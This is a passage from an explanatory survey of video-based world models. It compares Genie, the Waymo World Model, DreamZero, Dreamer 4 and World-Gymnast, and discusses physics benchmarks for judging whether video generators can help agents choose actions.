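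Adding an action input doesn't solve this problem, so it also applies to GAIA-1. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) describes the general case, in which hidden factors influence both the choice of action and its outcome. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) points out that a model with an action input can still learn false connections from passive data. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026), Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues have to assume conditions under which the two probabilities agree before they can use a video model to choose actions.

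The older systems had some protection because the agent gathered its own data. Finn and Levine's robots pushed objects mostly at random. If drivers slowed at random, pedestrians would step out just as often whether the car slowed or not, unless the slowing itself caused them to. An agent such as Dreamer chooses its actions less randomly, but it bases them on the same observations that its model receives, so it can't respond to something at the kerb that is missing from the model's input.

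The best defence of the premise is the word "varied". Someone filming from the pavement may have recorded a pedestrian who was waiting before the car slowed down. Internet video also shows people dropping things, pushing them over and trying again, which is closer to experiment. A network trained on enough different viewpoints might learn which explanation is right, but more dashboard footage from the same crossing would not help.

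### Likely futures and chosen ones

A generator without an action input has a further limitation, even if it has learned all the right causes. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, explains that such models "implicitly average over the actions" in their data. With o′ for the next observation and h for what came before, the average is

p(o′ | h) = Σₐ p(a | h) p(o′ | h, a)

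An agent needs p(o′ | h, a) to compare actions, while p(a | h) describes the habits of whoever appears in the videos. Suppose that 70% of drivers at a roundabout go straight, which is safe there, and 30% turn right, which ends in a collision with a cyclist one time in ten. A perfect generator then produces a collision in 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% of its videos. But a driver who has decided to turn right needs the estimate to be 10%, and one who has decided to go straight needs it to be 0%. More training can only bring a generator's estimate closer to 3%.

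OpenAI offered Sora's Minecraft videos as evidence of simulation. Sora generated both a player and a world that responded to that player, so the network may well have learned something like p(o′ | h, a), the probability of the next observation given the history and an action. But a user could not take control of the player. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom model was much cruder, but a controller could try different actions in it.

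### What scaling improves

The second premise has better support. Hu and colleagues trained smaller versions of GAIA-1's transformer, with 0.65 million to 650 million parameters, and fitted a curve to their errors on driving data not used in training. The curve accurately predicted the full-sized transformer's error, even though none of the smaller versions had used more than a twentieth as much computing power.

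The measure that improves so reliably is an average over whole images, though, so it gives little weight to small details that can matter a great deal. A bite mark covers few pixels, like the bullets that Oh and colleagues' models lost in Space Invaders. As a network gets the large and common patterns right, small errors make up more of the remaining loss, and training does more to correct them. This may be why bite marks appear at all in a model of Sora's size. But nobody can predict from the curve when glass will start to break correctly.

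The conclusion therefore depends on what a simulator is for. If it has to produce realistic scenes of the kind people film, both premises support OpenAI, and the admitted failures look like faults of an early version. Better prediction of ordinary video helps but is not enough if the simulator has to show what would happen after a particular action. Later experiments found that this difference matters in practice. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine video models and found that they responded only weakly and unselectively to changes made to the scene.

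### Can a caption stand in for an action?

A defender of the new usage can reply that Sora's text prompt is an action input. Given the same opening picture, the captions "she pushes the cup" and "she lifts the cup" specify different futures. Earlier frames can also supply an action, since a clip that begins with a hand moving towards the cup already contains the start of one. Yue and colleagues build this into their definition, which treats text commands, trajectories and actions alike as inputs that steer one generator. They compare the generator's role to that of the environment's dynamics in reinforcement learning.

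The reply is strong because the mathematics doesn't require an action to be a motor command, and a text instruction can sometimes describe what a robot does more usefully than seven joint angles. It also shows that one common objection goes too far, since the generator can produce another clip from a different instruction even though each finished clip is fixed. Chatellier (2026) makes this objection in *From language models to world models*, an article from the innovation laboratory of the French data protection authority, which denies that Sora is a world model because its videos are "fixed" and don't allow for alternative actions.

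Captions are still a poor substitute in one respect, because they often include the outcome. OpenAI's captioning model described existing clips, and a good description of a clip in which a waiter knocks a glass off a table will mention that the glass broke. Sora thus learned to make videos that match text describing the outcome. If the prompt says that a robot shoves a glass to the edge of a table, where it stops safely, the generator is likely to make the glass stop. A planner that compared such captions would favour the one that described the best outcome, much as the Doom controller favoured movements that stopped the monsters from firing. Even when a prompt leaves the outcome open, the language model that expands it can add one before Sora starts.

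A text that gives only the command avoids this, if the training data also pairs commands with what followed, including failures. But text is still imprecise. GAIA-1 receives a number for the curvature of the car's path at every step, while Sora receives one description for a whole clip and sometimes mixes up left and right. Opening frames are more exact than words, but they show an action that has already begun. To compare 40 possible pushes, as Finn and Levine's robot did, a robot using opening frames would need pictures of 40 pushes it had not made, and then a way to turn the best video into motor commands.

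Zhu draws a more modest conclusion than either side: if a generator has learned how scenes usually change, training on recordings with actions could build on that knowledge, perhaps with far fewer such recordings than a new model would need. Runway moved in the same direction in December 2025, exactly two years after its first announcement, when it released a system that it described as interactive and controllable. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) called the system "our first general world model".

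## Giving video models actions: playable worlds and robot training

A network trained on web video may have learned a lot about how scenes change, but the videos rarely record what the people in them pressed, steered or gripped. Some research groups infer these missing actions from the videos. Others further train an existing video generator on recordings that include actions. The newest systems, world action models, predict a robot's motor commands along with the frames.

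### Genie and its eight buttons

Google DeepMind published the first version of Genie in February 2024, the same month OpenAI presented Sora. The researchers trained it on videos of 2D platform games, in which a character runs and jumps across a scrolling screen (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, *Genie*, 2024). They had no record of the buttons the players had pressed, so they trained a network to infer a substitute, called a latent action, from each change between frames.

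Genie has three parts. A video tokenizer turns each frame into codes from a vocabulary of 1,024 and can turn them back into a picture. A latent action model assigns one of eight action codes to each change between frames. A dynamics model predicts the codes of the next frame from the earlier frames and the action codes.

The latent action model has two halves, an encoder E and a decoder D:

aₜ = E(x₁, …, xₜ, xₜ₊₁)

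x̂ₜ₊₁ = D(x₁, …, xₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

The encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame, xₜ₊₁. The decoder has to predict that next frame from only the earlier frames and the action codes, and training reduces the difference between its prediction, x̂ₜ₊₁, and the real frame. The encoder can't pass on the whole frame for the decoder to copy, because a frame of 160 by 90 pixels contains 43,200 colour values and a choice among eight codes carries only three bits.

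Suppose the character is standing on a ledge. The earlier frames already show the ledge, the sky and the character's clothes, but not whether the player is about to run left, run right or jump, so that move is the most useful thing for the encoder to pass on. The codes therefore come to work like buttons, although nobody has labelled them.

The dynamics model learns by predicting frame codes that are hidden during training, at least half of them on average. To play, a person supplies a starting picture and picks a number for each step. The encoder and decoder are no longer needed because the player now chooses the code. Players have to find out what each number does, as they would with an unfamiliar controller, but Bruce and colleagues found that the meanings stayed the same from one scene to another.

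The team started with 55 million clips of 16 seconds each and kept the best 6.8 million, about 30,000 hours at ten frames per second. The full system has 10.7 billion parameters, nearly all of them in the dynamics model.

To measure the codes' effect, the researchers regenerated recorded clips twice, once with codes inferred from the real clip and once with random codes. In a smaller version of Genie, the random codes raised the squared pixel error after four frames by roughly 55%. The researchers also trained a model on robot videos without the recorded motor commands. Its codes came to represent arm movements such as down, up and left, and the model learned how a bag of crisps deforms when the arm pushes it.

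Latent actions can also help an agent learn by imitation. The team tested this on CoinRun, a platform game that was probably not in the training data. They used the latent action model to label videos of expert play with action codes, then trained a policy to predict those codes. With 200 examples that included the real button presses, they could translate the codes into buttons. The policy then did as well as one trained on the expert's real actions.

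Bruce and colleagues described Genie as a kind of world model and kept the older requirement that a user can control each frame. In their classification, earlier world models offered this control but needed recorded actions for training, while video generators didn't need recorded actions but took one instruction for a whole clip. Genie was trained on video alone and let users control each frame.

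Because the encoder receives the next frame, its code can describe anything that helps to predict that frame, including things the player did not control. In a platform game, the player's character causes much of the unpredictable change. On a busy street, the encoder might use some of its codes for a passing lorry, and a user who picked one of those codes would control the lorry. A code can also contain part of an outcome, as Sora's captions often did. With only eight codes and a tenth of a second between frames, a code can contain little of the outcome, but a robot arm would need a richer set of codes. Using real actions is safer where they are available. *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration* (2024), which rebuilt Genie on a smaller scale, includes a version that uses real actions to avoid the uncertainty of inferring them.

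### From Genie to the Waymo World Model

The first Genie could take only the last 16 frames into account, or 1.6 seconds of play, and it produced about one frame per second. Its successors improved on both:

| | Genie, February 2024 | Genie 2, December 2024 | Genie 3, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 2D platform games | 3D worlds | 3D worlds, many of them photorealistic |
| Controls | 8 latent actions | Keyboard and mouse | Navigation, plus text that changes the scene |
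| Resolution | 160 × 90 | 360p | 720p |
| Speed | About 1 frame per second | Real time only at reduced quality | 24 frames per second |
| Consistency | 16 frames of memory | Up to a minute, mostly 10 to 20 seconds | A few minutes |

*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) replaced the numbered codes with keyboard and mouse controls. The researchers also put SIMA, a DeepMind agent that follows written instructions in video games, into the generated worlds. They told it to open a blue door in one demonstration and a red one in another. The resolution in the table comes from PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google’s Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025).

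Genie 3 creates a world from a written description. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) reports that the model can reproduce things that went out of view as much as a minute earlier, such as the trees beside a building. This is harder than keeping a finished clip consistent, because the model generates each frame from its own earlier frames and small errors build up. It has no stored 3D map, and one of its researchers told Google's blog that no game engine runs in the background. The model therefore has to produce a reflection in a mirror, or a ball that rolls when bumped, by predicting the next frame.

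Genie 3 is a learned dynamics model in the older sense, except that it lacks a reward, but it offers an agent few actions. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) note in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that it supports only camera movements and one general "interact" button. A user can also type in an event, such as a change in the weather, but that is not an action by the agent. An agent could practise finding the kitchen in such a world but could hardly practise clearing the table. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list the narrow range of actions among the model's limitations, along with poor modelling of several agents at once. They also tested SIMA in Genie 3 and reported that it could carry out longer sequences of actions than before.

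A prototype based on Genie 3 opened to paying subscribers in the United States in January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). Genie 4 followed in October. It generates sound as well as pictures, and a single run lasts up to two minutes, about twice as long as before, according to a Chinese technology news report (杨, 2026, *谷歌新一代世界模型 Genie 4 发布，可生成 120 秒时长内容*). The comparison is presumably with the subscribers' version, since DeepMind had already reported several minutes for Genie 3. Subscribers gained access to Genie 4 on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). The researchers told heise online (*Like 2021 with LLMs*) that they were thinking mainly of robotics and disaster simulation, though games are the obvious use.

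The clearest example of a Genie model used as a world model in the older sense is in self-driving. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, a version of Genie 3 further trained for driving. It generates both camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Genie 3 had learned from ordinary 2D video, so the further training had to teach it what lidar readings look like.

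Waymo's engineers can control the simulation through the car's driving inputs, the layout of the road and its traffic, and text. They have generated a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant in the road, which a fleet of cars would rarely or never record. The company did not disclose the model's resolution, its frame rate or how long its scenes stay consistent, but it described a more efficient variant for longer scenes.

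Engineers can use the driving input to simulate what would have happened if a Waymo car that gave way in a recorded drive had kept going. Older simulators that reconstruct a recorded scene in 3D fail when the simulated car goes too far from the original route, because no camera recorded the view from there. The Waymo World Model can fill in the missing view. But as with GAIA-1's oncoming car, engineers can't use the recording to check how the other driver would have reacted, and Waymo's only evidence is sample videos.

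### Adding recorded actions to a general model

Waymo's method of further training on data with actions has become a common way to turn a general video generator into a simulator. UniSim, an early system described in *Learning Interactive Real-World Simulators* (2023), mixed different kinds of data from the start and accepted actions ranging from written instructions to robot controls. This let one model draw on many sources, but it also let users ask for things that made no sense in the scene. For example, given the instruction "wash hands" in a scene with a robot on a tabletop, UniSim could turn the table into a sink. It also based its predictions on only a few recent frames, so if a robot put an apple in a drawer and reopened the drawer later, the apple could be gone.

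The chipmaker NVIDIA turned the two-stage approach into a product for other developers. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) introduced a family of general video models with freely available parameters. A company with a robot or car can fine-tune one of these models on its own recordings. NVIDIA called the general model a "world foundation model" and the fine-tuned versions "customized world models". The platform also includes tools for selecting video and compressing it into codes.

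*Cosmos 3* (2026) uses "world model" more broadly than earlier versions did. It describes a single system that handles language, images, video, sound and actions, and calls it an "omnimodal world model". Its conclusion, however, says that the system reduces the need to combine separate video generators, world models and action models. The term means the whole system in the title, but in the conclusion it means one component among several, as it did for Ha and Schmidhuber.

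How many recorded actions does such a model need? Hafner and colleagues measured this for Dreamer 4, which they trained on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft. They had the mouse and keyboard actions for all of it but hid most of them from some versions of the model. They then compared each version's predictions with real recordings. On the scale below, 0% is the score of a model trained without any actions and 100% that of a model trained with all of them:

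| Hours of video with actions | Pixel accuracy | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 85% | 100% |
| 2,541 | 100% | 100% |

In a second test, the model received actions only for the Overworld, the part of Minecraft with forests and oceans. The game's other two regions look very different, and the model's training video of them had no actions. It still achieved 76% of the possible gain in pixel accuracy in those regions.

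These results support Zhu's suggestion that a model that can already predict how scenes change needs far fewer recordings with actions. But this was a favourable case, because all the video showed the same game with the same controls. Web video shows human hands, while a robot may have a gripper. The scores are also based on whole images, so they can miss small errors that matter to an agent. Just adding an action input may achieve little, as Besnier and colleagues found when they gave their driving models the car's path.

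### Predicting the frames and the movements together

A robot can also use a video generator to make a video of the task going well, then work out which movements would produce that video. This doesn't require the generator to predict the result of a given action. Early versions used separate networks for the two steps, while world action models do both in one network.

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes DreamZero, a system of this kind built at NVIDIA. DreamZero started from Wan 2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters trained on web video. To collect robot data, people remotely operated an AgiBot G1, a mobile two-armed robot, for about 500 hours in 22 places, including homes, restaurants and supermarkets. They did many different tasks instead of repeating a few.

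The training is much like that of other diffusion models, except that the program adds noise to the motor commands as well as to the compressed video, and the network learns to clean up both. The result estimates

p(frames, movements | history, instruction) = p(frames | history, instruction) × p(movements | history, frames)

The first factor on the right is a video forecast. The second, called inverse dynamics, infers the movements that caused a change. If the instruction is to untie a shoelace, DreamZero generates a short video of the robot's grippers pulling the lace, along with the matching commands.

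DreamZero copies what a skilled operator would probably do. Unlike a planner with a learned dynamics model, it does not compare two ways of pulling the lace or check whether its chosen movement would untie it. Copying the habits of the people in the data is a weakness in a simulator, but it is useful in a system that imitates people, provided the people in the robot data were good at their tasks. Ye and colleagues make the same distinction between DreamZero and Dreamer, which predicts the results of actions and so needs planning or further training before it can act.

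Each round covers 1.6 seconds and 48 movements. While the robot carries them out, the network computes the next round. It then replaces the frames it predicted with real camera images, so errors in the video do not build up from one round to the next. A simple version took 5.7 seconds to compute each round, which was too slow. The team cut this to 0.15 seconds on two of NVIDIA's most powerful processors. Part of the gain came from cleaning up the video in one step instead of four, which lowered progress on a table-clearing task from 83% to 74%.

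Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero with the main rival approach, vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA starts from a network trained on pictures and text from the web, and learns to turn a camera image and an instruction directly into motor commands, without making an explicit forecast. The web knowledge helps it find the right object, for instance when asked to move a can to a picture of Taylor Swift. But static images contain little about how things move, so a VLA tends to fail at motions that were not in its robot training data.

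The tests took place in rooms and with objects that were new to the robots:

| Test | DreamZero | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, familiar tasks, average progress | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, new tasks, average progress | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka arm, new tasks, average progress | 49% | 33% |
| Franka arm, new tasks, completed | 22.5% | 12.5% |

"Progress" gives partial credit, so a robot that picks up a shoelace but doesn't untie it still scores something. Completion rates are much lower. On the Franka arm, a separate version of DreamZero trained on public data completed 9 of 40 attempts, and the best VLA completed 5. The AgiBot results are stronger evidence because each row covers 80 attempts per system, and the VLAs had the advantage of thousands of hours of earlier training on other robots. VLAs without that training made almost no progress, even at a size similar to DreamZero's.

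The comparison doesn't show whether predicting video is what helps, because DreamZero also starts from a network that was pretrained differently. Both the video prediction and the pretraining may matter. Ye and colleagues found that most of DreamZero's failures began with a mistake in the generated video, which the robot's actions then followed closely. A smaller video model with 5 billion parameters made 21% progress on simple tasks, compared with 50% for the full-sized model under the same conditions.

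Another experiment tested whether the system could learn from video without recorded movements. The team added 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the new tasks, and average progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. Twenty minutes of video from another robot raised it to 55.4%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the standard errors are 8 to 10 percentage points. But a VLA trained only on pairs of images and commands could not use such video.

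VLAs remain competitive in other ways. After further training on particular tasks, the best of them did about as well as DreamZero at folding shirts and clearing tables, though not at packing fruit. They can run at more than 20 rounds a second on consumer hardware. DreamZero's memory covers only about six seconds, and it struggles with tasks that need sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key. *Action Images* (2026) argues that DreamZero's separate action components waste some of what the video model has learned. Its own system draws the arm's movements as images, so the video generator can produce them without extra components.

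### Practising inside a video model

Dreamer 4 uses its world model in the older way, as a place for the agent to practise. Unlike DreamerV3, which learned Minecraft by playing it, Dreamer 4 never plays the real game during training. This makes it more relevant to robots that can't safely practise on household objects.

Training has three stages:

1. The model learns from the recordings to predict the next compressed frame, given the earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
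2. Hafner and colleagues add outputs for actions and rewards. The policy learns to imitate the players at 20 tasks, and the reward output learns to predict when a task is complete.
3. The policy practises in rollouts that start from recorded situations, and reinforcement learning favours the actions that lead to more predicted reward. The model itself no longer changes.

Two precautions keep the model from predicting success too often. The policy receives the task as an input, but the part of the network that predicts frames does not. Otherwise the frame predictor could learn that players who want a pickaxe usually get one, and predict success whatever the policy did. For the same reason, the frame predictor trains on randomly drawn clips during the second stage, not on clips selected because a player succeeded. A separate constraint keeps the policy close to the players' behaviour, which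 makes errors in the model harder to exploit.

The team tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 real one-hour games. It made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29% of them. A VLA built on Google's Gemma 3 and trained on the same recordings did so in 11%. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of games, or about seven, and was the first agent to do this without playing the game in training. Adding practice in the model also worked better than imitation alone, most of all on the hardest steps.

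A person can also play inside the model, which directly tests whether it follows actions. A human player attempted 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in Oasis, the best earlier model of Minecraft. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis would often add a large structure the player had not built. It had apparently learned to predict what players tend to do next, and generated that regardless of the player's actual actions. Dreamer 4's memory covered only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

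Minecraft is a game, but Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) worked with real robots. In *World-Gymnast*, they trained a robot's policy in a video model and then tested it on real arms. The policy, OpenVLA-OFT, was a vision-language-action model (VLA) that had already learned from human demonstrations. So the two rival approaches can work together, with a video model helping to train a policy that then acts without it.

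Each practice session starts with a photograph and an instruction. The VLA chooses movements, and a video model called WorldGym, trained on recordings from many robots, generates what the camera would show. After up to 40 steps, GPT-4o, a general AI model from OpenAI, judges whether the robot in the video has completed the task, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The program makes eight attempts and scores each one against the others:

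score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success scores about 1.6 and each failure about −0.5. Training makes the movements in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the program skips the group because the outcomes don't differ.

The researchers tested the result on a public facility with real robot arms, with 50 attempts at each of four tasks that had not been part of the practice:

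| Task | Demonstrations only | Plus imitation of successes in the video model | Plus practice in a hand-written simulator | Plus practice in the video model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 30% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 17% | 40% | 78% |

Practice in the video model gave the best results on three of the four tasks, even though the hand-written simulator included copies of the test scenes. The simulators may not account for all of the difference. The policy succeeded so rarely in the hand-written one that Sharma and colleagues had to reward partial progress there, so the two versions learned from different rewards. The comparison with imitation is cleaner because both versions used the same video model. Copying the attempts that GPT-4o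 had judged successful helped far less than learning from successes and failures together. Sharma and colleagues suspect that copying reproduces the errors of both the video model and GPT-4o.

They also had the policy practise from a photograph of the test scene itself. Success at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100%, but the policy generally got worse at the other tasks. In another experiment, they recorded about 100 real attempts at each task, trained the video model further on these recordings and let the policy practise in it again. Success at closing the drawer reached 95%.

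That last experiment follows Dyna's loop, which Sharma and colleagues credit to Sutton. They also warn of the old danger that a policy could learn to exploit physics that exists only in the generated video, and that GPT-4o may reward a failure by mistake.

Dyna's model could not be reused because its table described only one maze, and Dreamer's third version learned a new model for each task. WorldGym can start from a photograph of a new scene, if it is similar enough to the training data, and the judge can assess attempts at an instruction for which nobody has written a reward function. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* describes this as a progression from task-specific world models to "foundation models" that many tasks can share. DreamZero and the Waymo World Model build on web video, but the two models used for practice learned from other recordings, Dreamer 4 from Minecraft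 and WorldGym from robots.

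## Tests of whether video generators can do the older job

Sharma and colleagues' robot arms got better at three of four tasks after practice in a video model, so at least one such model has done the older job in a few tabletop scenes. Whether video generators can do it more widely depends on what one tests. A video of a robot lifting a wet mug can look real even if the mug passes through the gripper, which is physically impossible. Even a video that obeys the laws of physics can be wrong about whether the grip would have held the mug, which is what the robot needs to know. Separate evidence is therefore needed that a model's videos look real, that they obey physics and that they help an agent choose well.

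### Shapes that obey known laws

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's argument for Sora in a world simple enough to check. They wrote a 2D simulator in which coloured shapes move exactly according to classical mechanics, and used its videos to train diffusion models with the same kind of architecture as Sora.

In the simplest test, a ball crosses the screen at constant speed. The model receives the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generates the rest. A program then measures the ball's speed in the generated video and compares it with the true speed. Because the measurement isn't perfect, even the simulator's own videos have an error of 0.010.

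For speeds and sizes within the training range, the models came close to that limit. The smallest model, with 22.5 million parameters, had an error of 0.022 when trained on 30,000 videos. The largest of the main series, with 310 million parameters, had an error of 0.012 when trained on 3 million videos. For balls outside the training range, the same large model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as high. More data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. As the training set of a medium-sized model grew from 30,000 videos to 300,000 and then 3 million, this error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358. Results were similar for collisions and thrown balls.

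Further experiments by Kang and colleagues suggest why. They trained a model on fast balls that moved in both directions, then gave it the opening frames of a slow ball moving right. Sometimes the ball reversed and went left, apparently because the model was imitating the most similar training clip. They trained another model only on red balls and blue squares. When they gave it opening frames of a red square or a blue ball, the red square became a ball and the blue ball became a square in all 1,400 tests.

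New combinations of familiar things went much better. For this test, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, such as jars, bars and sticks, which fell and collided. That allows 70 different sets of objects. The researchers kept ten sets for testing and trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 videos of each. People then marked the generated videos that looked physically implausible:

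| Sets of objects in training | Implausible videos, new sets | Structural similarity to the true video, new sets |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 67% | 0.943 |
| 30 | 18% | 0.950 |
| 60 | 10% | 0.951 |

The last column shows a standard measure of how closely generated frames resemble real ones. It barely changed while the share of implausible videos fell from two thirds to a tenth, so it did not reflect most of the improvement. Network size also mattered, as a smaller model trained on all 60 sets produced 24% implausible videos.

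These results support part of OpenAI's case. When Kang and colleagues left a gap in the range of collision speeds in the training data but kept examples on every side of it, the error inside the gap stayed small. Internet video might leave few gaps that matter. But a robot's speed, joint angles, camera position and surroundings all vary at once, and the researchers doubt that any collection of videos could cover all the combinations.

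The models were small and trained only on simple shapes, so the study can't show how a generator trained on videos of millions of real falls would behave. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) tested OpenSora, an openly available generator, after further training on simulated falls, throws and ramps. Its error in acceleration nearly doubled when the drops were higher, the throws faster and the ramps steeper than in that training. Rewarding the generator for motion that fits Newton's laws reduced the errors, including outside the training range, but this requires someone to already know the relevant law and write it into the reward.

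Long chains of events remain hard as well. *Apple-π* (2026) found that video models generally did worse when several laws applied in turn, as when a falling object lands and then pushes something else. The model has to carry the position and speed at the end of one stage correctly into the next. The models also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, although the laws were the same.

### Real experiments on camera

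Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, used real footage instead. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, has 66 small experiments with solids, fluids, light, heat and magnets. In one, a row of dominoes falls until it reaches a rubber duck standing in a gap in the row. The team filmed each experiment twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos. A model receives the first three seconds, or only the last frame of them, usually with a written description of the set-up, and must generate the remaining five seconds.

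Four measures compare the result with the real recording. Three of them concern movement: where it happens, where and when it happens, and where and how much. Each is an overlap of the form

overlap = area where both videos show movement / area where either does

The fourth measure is the average squared difference between pixels. No two real takes are identical, so the researchers use the match between two real takes as the standard for generated videos. On the three movement measures, two real takes overlap by only about 53% to 66%. If they overlap by 66% on one measure and a generated video reaches 33%, the model scores 50 out of 100 on that measure.

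The eight model versions in the first round included Sora, and the best scored 29.5. Motamed and colleagues also found that a model's score had no relation to how realistic its videos looked. Common measures of visual quality are unlikely to reveal physical errors. Fréchet Video Distance, for example, compares the overall statistics of generated and real videos and doesn't specifically penalise impossible events.

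Other benchmarks rely on judgement. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video a mark for each of five physical laws it obeys, such as that liquids flow naturally and that solid objects don't pass through each other. A clip in which a ball stops just short of the duck could earn all five marks even if the real ball knocked the duck over. Physics-IQ would penalise that clip. But it can also penalise a reasonable prediction when chance decides which way the duck falls, and filming a second take corrects for this only partly.

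The text prompts used in these tests are another problem. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when a prompt mentions a falling apple, it is unclear whether the apple falls because the model has learned how things fall or because the text said so. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) treat a good prompt as an exam question, which gives the set-up without the answer. They checked the benchmark's 198 descriptions and found 69 unclear or wrong. They also found 59 recordings with unrelated movement that affected the score.

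Rädsch and colleagues corrected these faults and changed the scoring so that every video counts equally. On the new scale, six models scored between 25.3 and 34.8. These scores aren't comparable with those on the original scale, where the record had reached 62.6. The changes also moved Wan 2.2, an open video generator, from first place to third.

Their tests of Sora 2, the successor to Sora, show how much a score can depend on things other than physics. On the original scale, Sora 2 scored 42.8 in October 2025 but 12.7 in April 2026 with the same prompts. New prompts, which among other changes called for a fixed camera, doubled the April score to 25.3, largely because the camera moved less. Physics-IQ counts any change in the picture as movement, so a drifting camera lowers the score even if the objects move correctly.

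By the autumn of 2026, the best scores on the corrected benchmark were well above those of June. O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2026), in *K2V*, report these, among others:

| System | Physics-IQ Verified score |
|---|---|
| K2V, using Wan 2.2 | 55.0 |
| FLUX 3 (large) | 51.1 |
| Odyssey 3 Pro | 50.0 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 42.7 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 |
| Wan 2.2 alone | 32.2 |
| Sora 2 | 26.5 |

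O'Mahony and colleagues propose a method called K2V. A language model predicts what should happen in the scene, an image editor draws a few key moments, and Wan 2.2 fills in the frames between them. This adds 22.8 points without further training the video generator, so most of the improvement in physics comes from the language model. Balls still sometimes wrongly roll along curved paths between two correct key frames, and in one scene the language model predicted that an unbalanced stack of blocks would be stable.

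It may not matter to an agent which part of a system supplies the physics, but speed matters. K2V took about a minute to plan a typical scene, and Wan 2.2 then took around 32 minutes to generate five seconds of video. Finn and Levine's robot compared 40 possible pushes before each movement. At K2V and Wan 2.2's speed, comparing that many one after another would take about 22 hours.

Physics-IQ doesn't test whether a model can predict the effects of an agent's choices, because each experiment is already under way when the model starts predicting. A high score shows that a model can continue a video of falling dominoes, but not that it could predict what would have happened if someone had first removed the rubber duck in their path.

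### Putting the model in the loop

A more direct test is to give the model to an agent and count how often the agent succeeds. *World-in-World* (2025) does this for a range of generative world models on four tasks. The agent proposes several plans, the model generates what each would lead to, and the agent revises its plan before it acts. After acting, it observes the real result and plans again. A common interface translates the agent's actions into whatever input each model accepts, such as text or a camera path, so the same planning method works with different models.

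The main finding was a large gap between visual quality and task success, so the models with the best-looking videos were not necessarily the most useful. Pretrained video generators got better results when they were trained further on more data and when they used more computation at the time of the decision.

*World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) explains that closed-loop tests also reveal compounding errors, which tests on recordings miss because each test starts again from real frames.

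An agent can fail in the loop for reasons other than its model. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that the agent also needs good exploration, a suitable reward and an effective search. If a robot never considers gripping the mug by its handle, an accurate model of that grip is no use to it. Using the same planner for every model makes the comparison fairer, but the models might have ranked differently with another planner.

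*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) uses a video model to test policies before anyone runs them on a robot. Veo is Google's video generator, and Gemini Robotics is Google's family of models for controlling robots. As in *World-Gymnast*, the policy acts inside the video model, but it does not train there. If simulated success matches real success, a team can compare many policies without wearing out robots.

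The study measured agreement in two ways. The first, Pearson correlation, is 1 when simulated success rises linearly with real success. It can be 1 even if the simulator halves every policy's success rate, which doesn't matter to someone who only wants to find the best policy. The second measures ranking errors. For each policy, it takes the largest number of places by which the simulator ranks it below a policy that is worse in reality, then averages these numbers across policies.

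Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time on a real robot, and 70%, 30% and 50% in the simulator. The correlation is 0.5. The simulator ranks the second policy one place below the third, so the average violation is one third of a place, but a user would still pick the best policy because the simulator ranks it first.

Choromanski and colleagues also tested policies in unfamiliar conditions and searched for unsafe behaviour, which is risky to provoke with a real robot arm. Their safety findings were qualitative, so they can show that a danger exists but not how often it would occur.

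Agreement on a fixed set of policies doesn't rule out model exploitation, because a policy that later trains inside the simulator may end up in situations that none of the tested policies encountered.

### Judging a world model by decisions

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?*, argue that many papers make claims about usefulness that their tests can't support. They arrange the tests on a scale of eight levels, which the robot and its mug can illustrate:

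| Level | What a test checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Realism | The video of the grasp looks real |
| 1 | Match with recordings | The frames resemble a recorded grasp |
| 2 | Match with the instruction | The robot reaches for the mug and not the bowl |
| 3 | Physical plausibility | The mug doesn't pass through the gripper |
| 4 | Effect of actions | A looser grip makes the mug slip, as it would in reality |
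| 5 | Outcomes and rewards | The predicted number of broken mugs is right |
| 6 | Ranking of policies | The policy that breaks fewer mugs gets the higher score |
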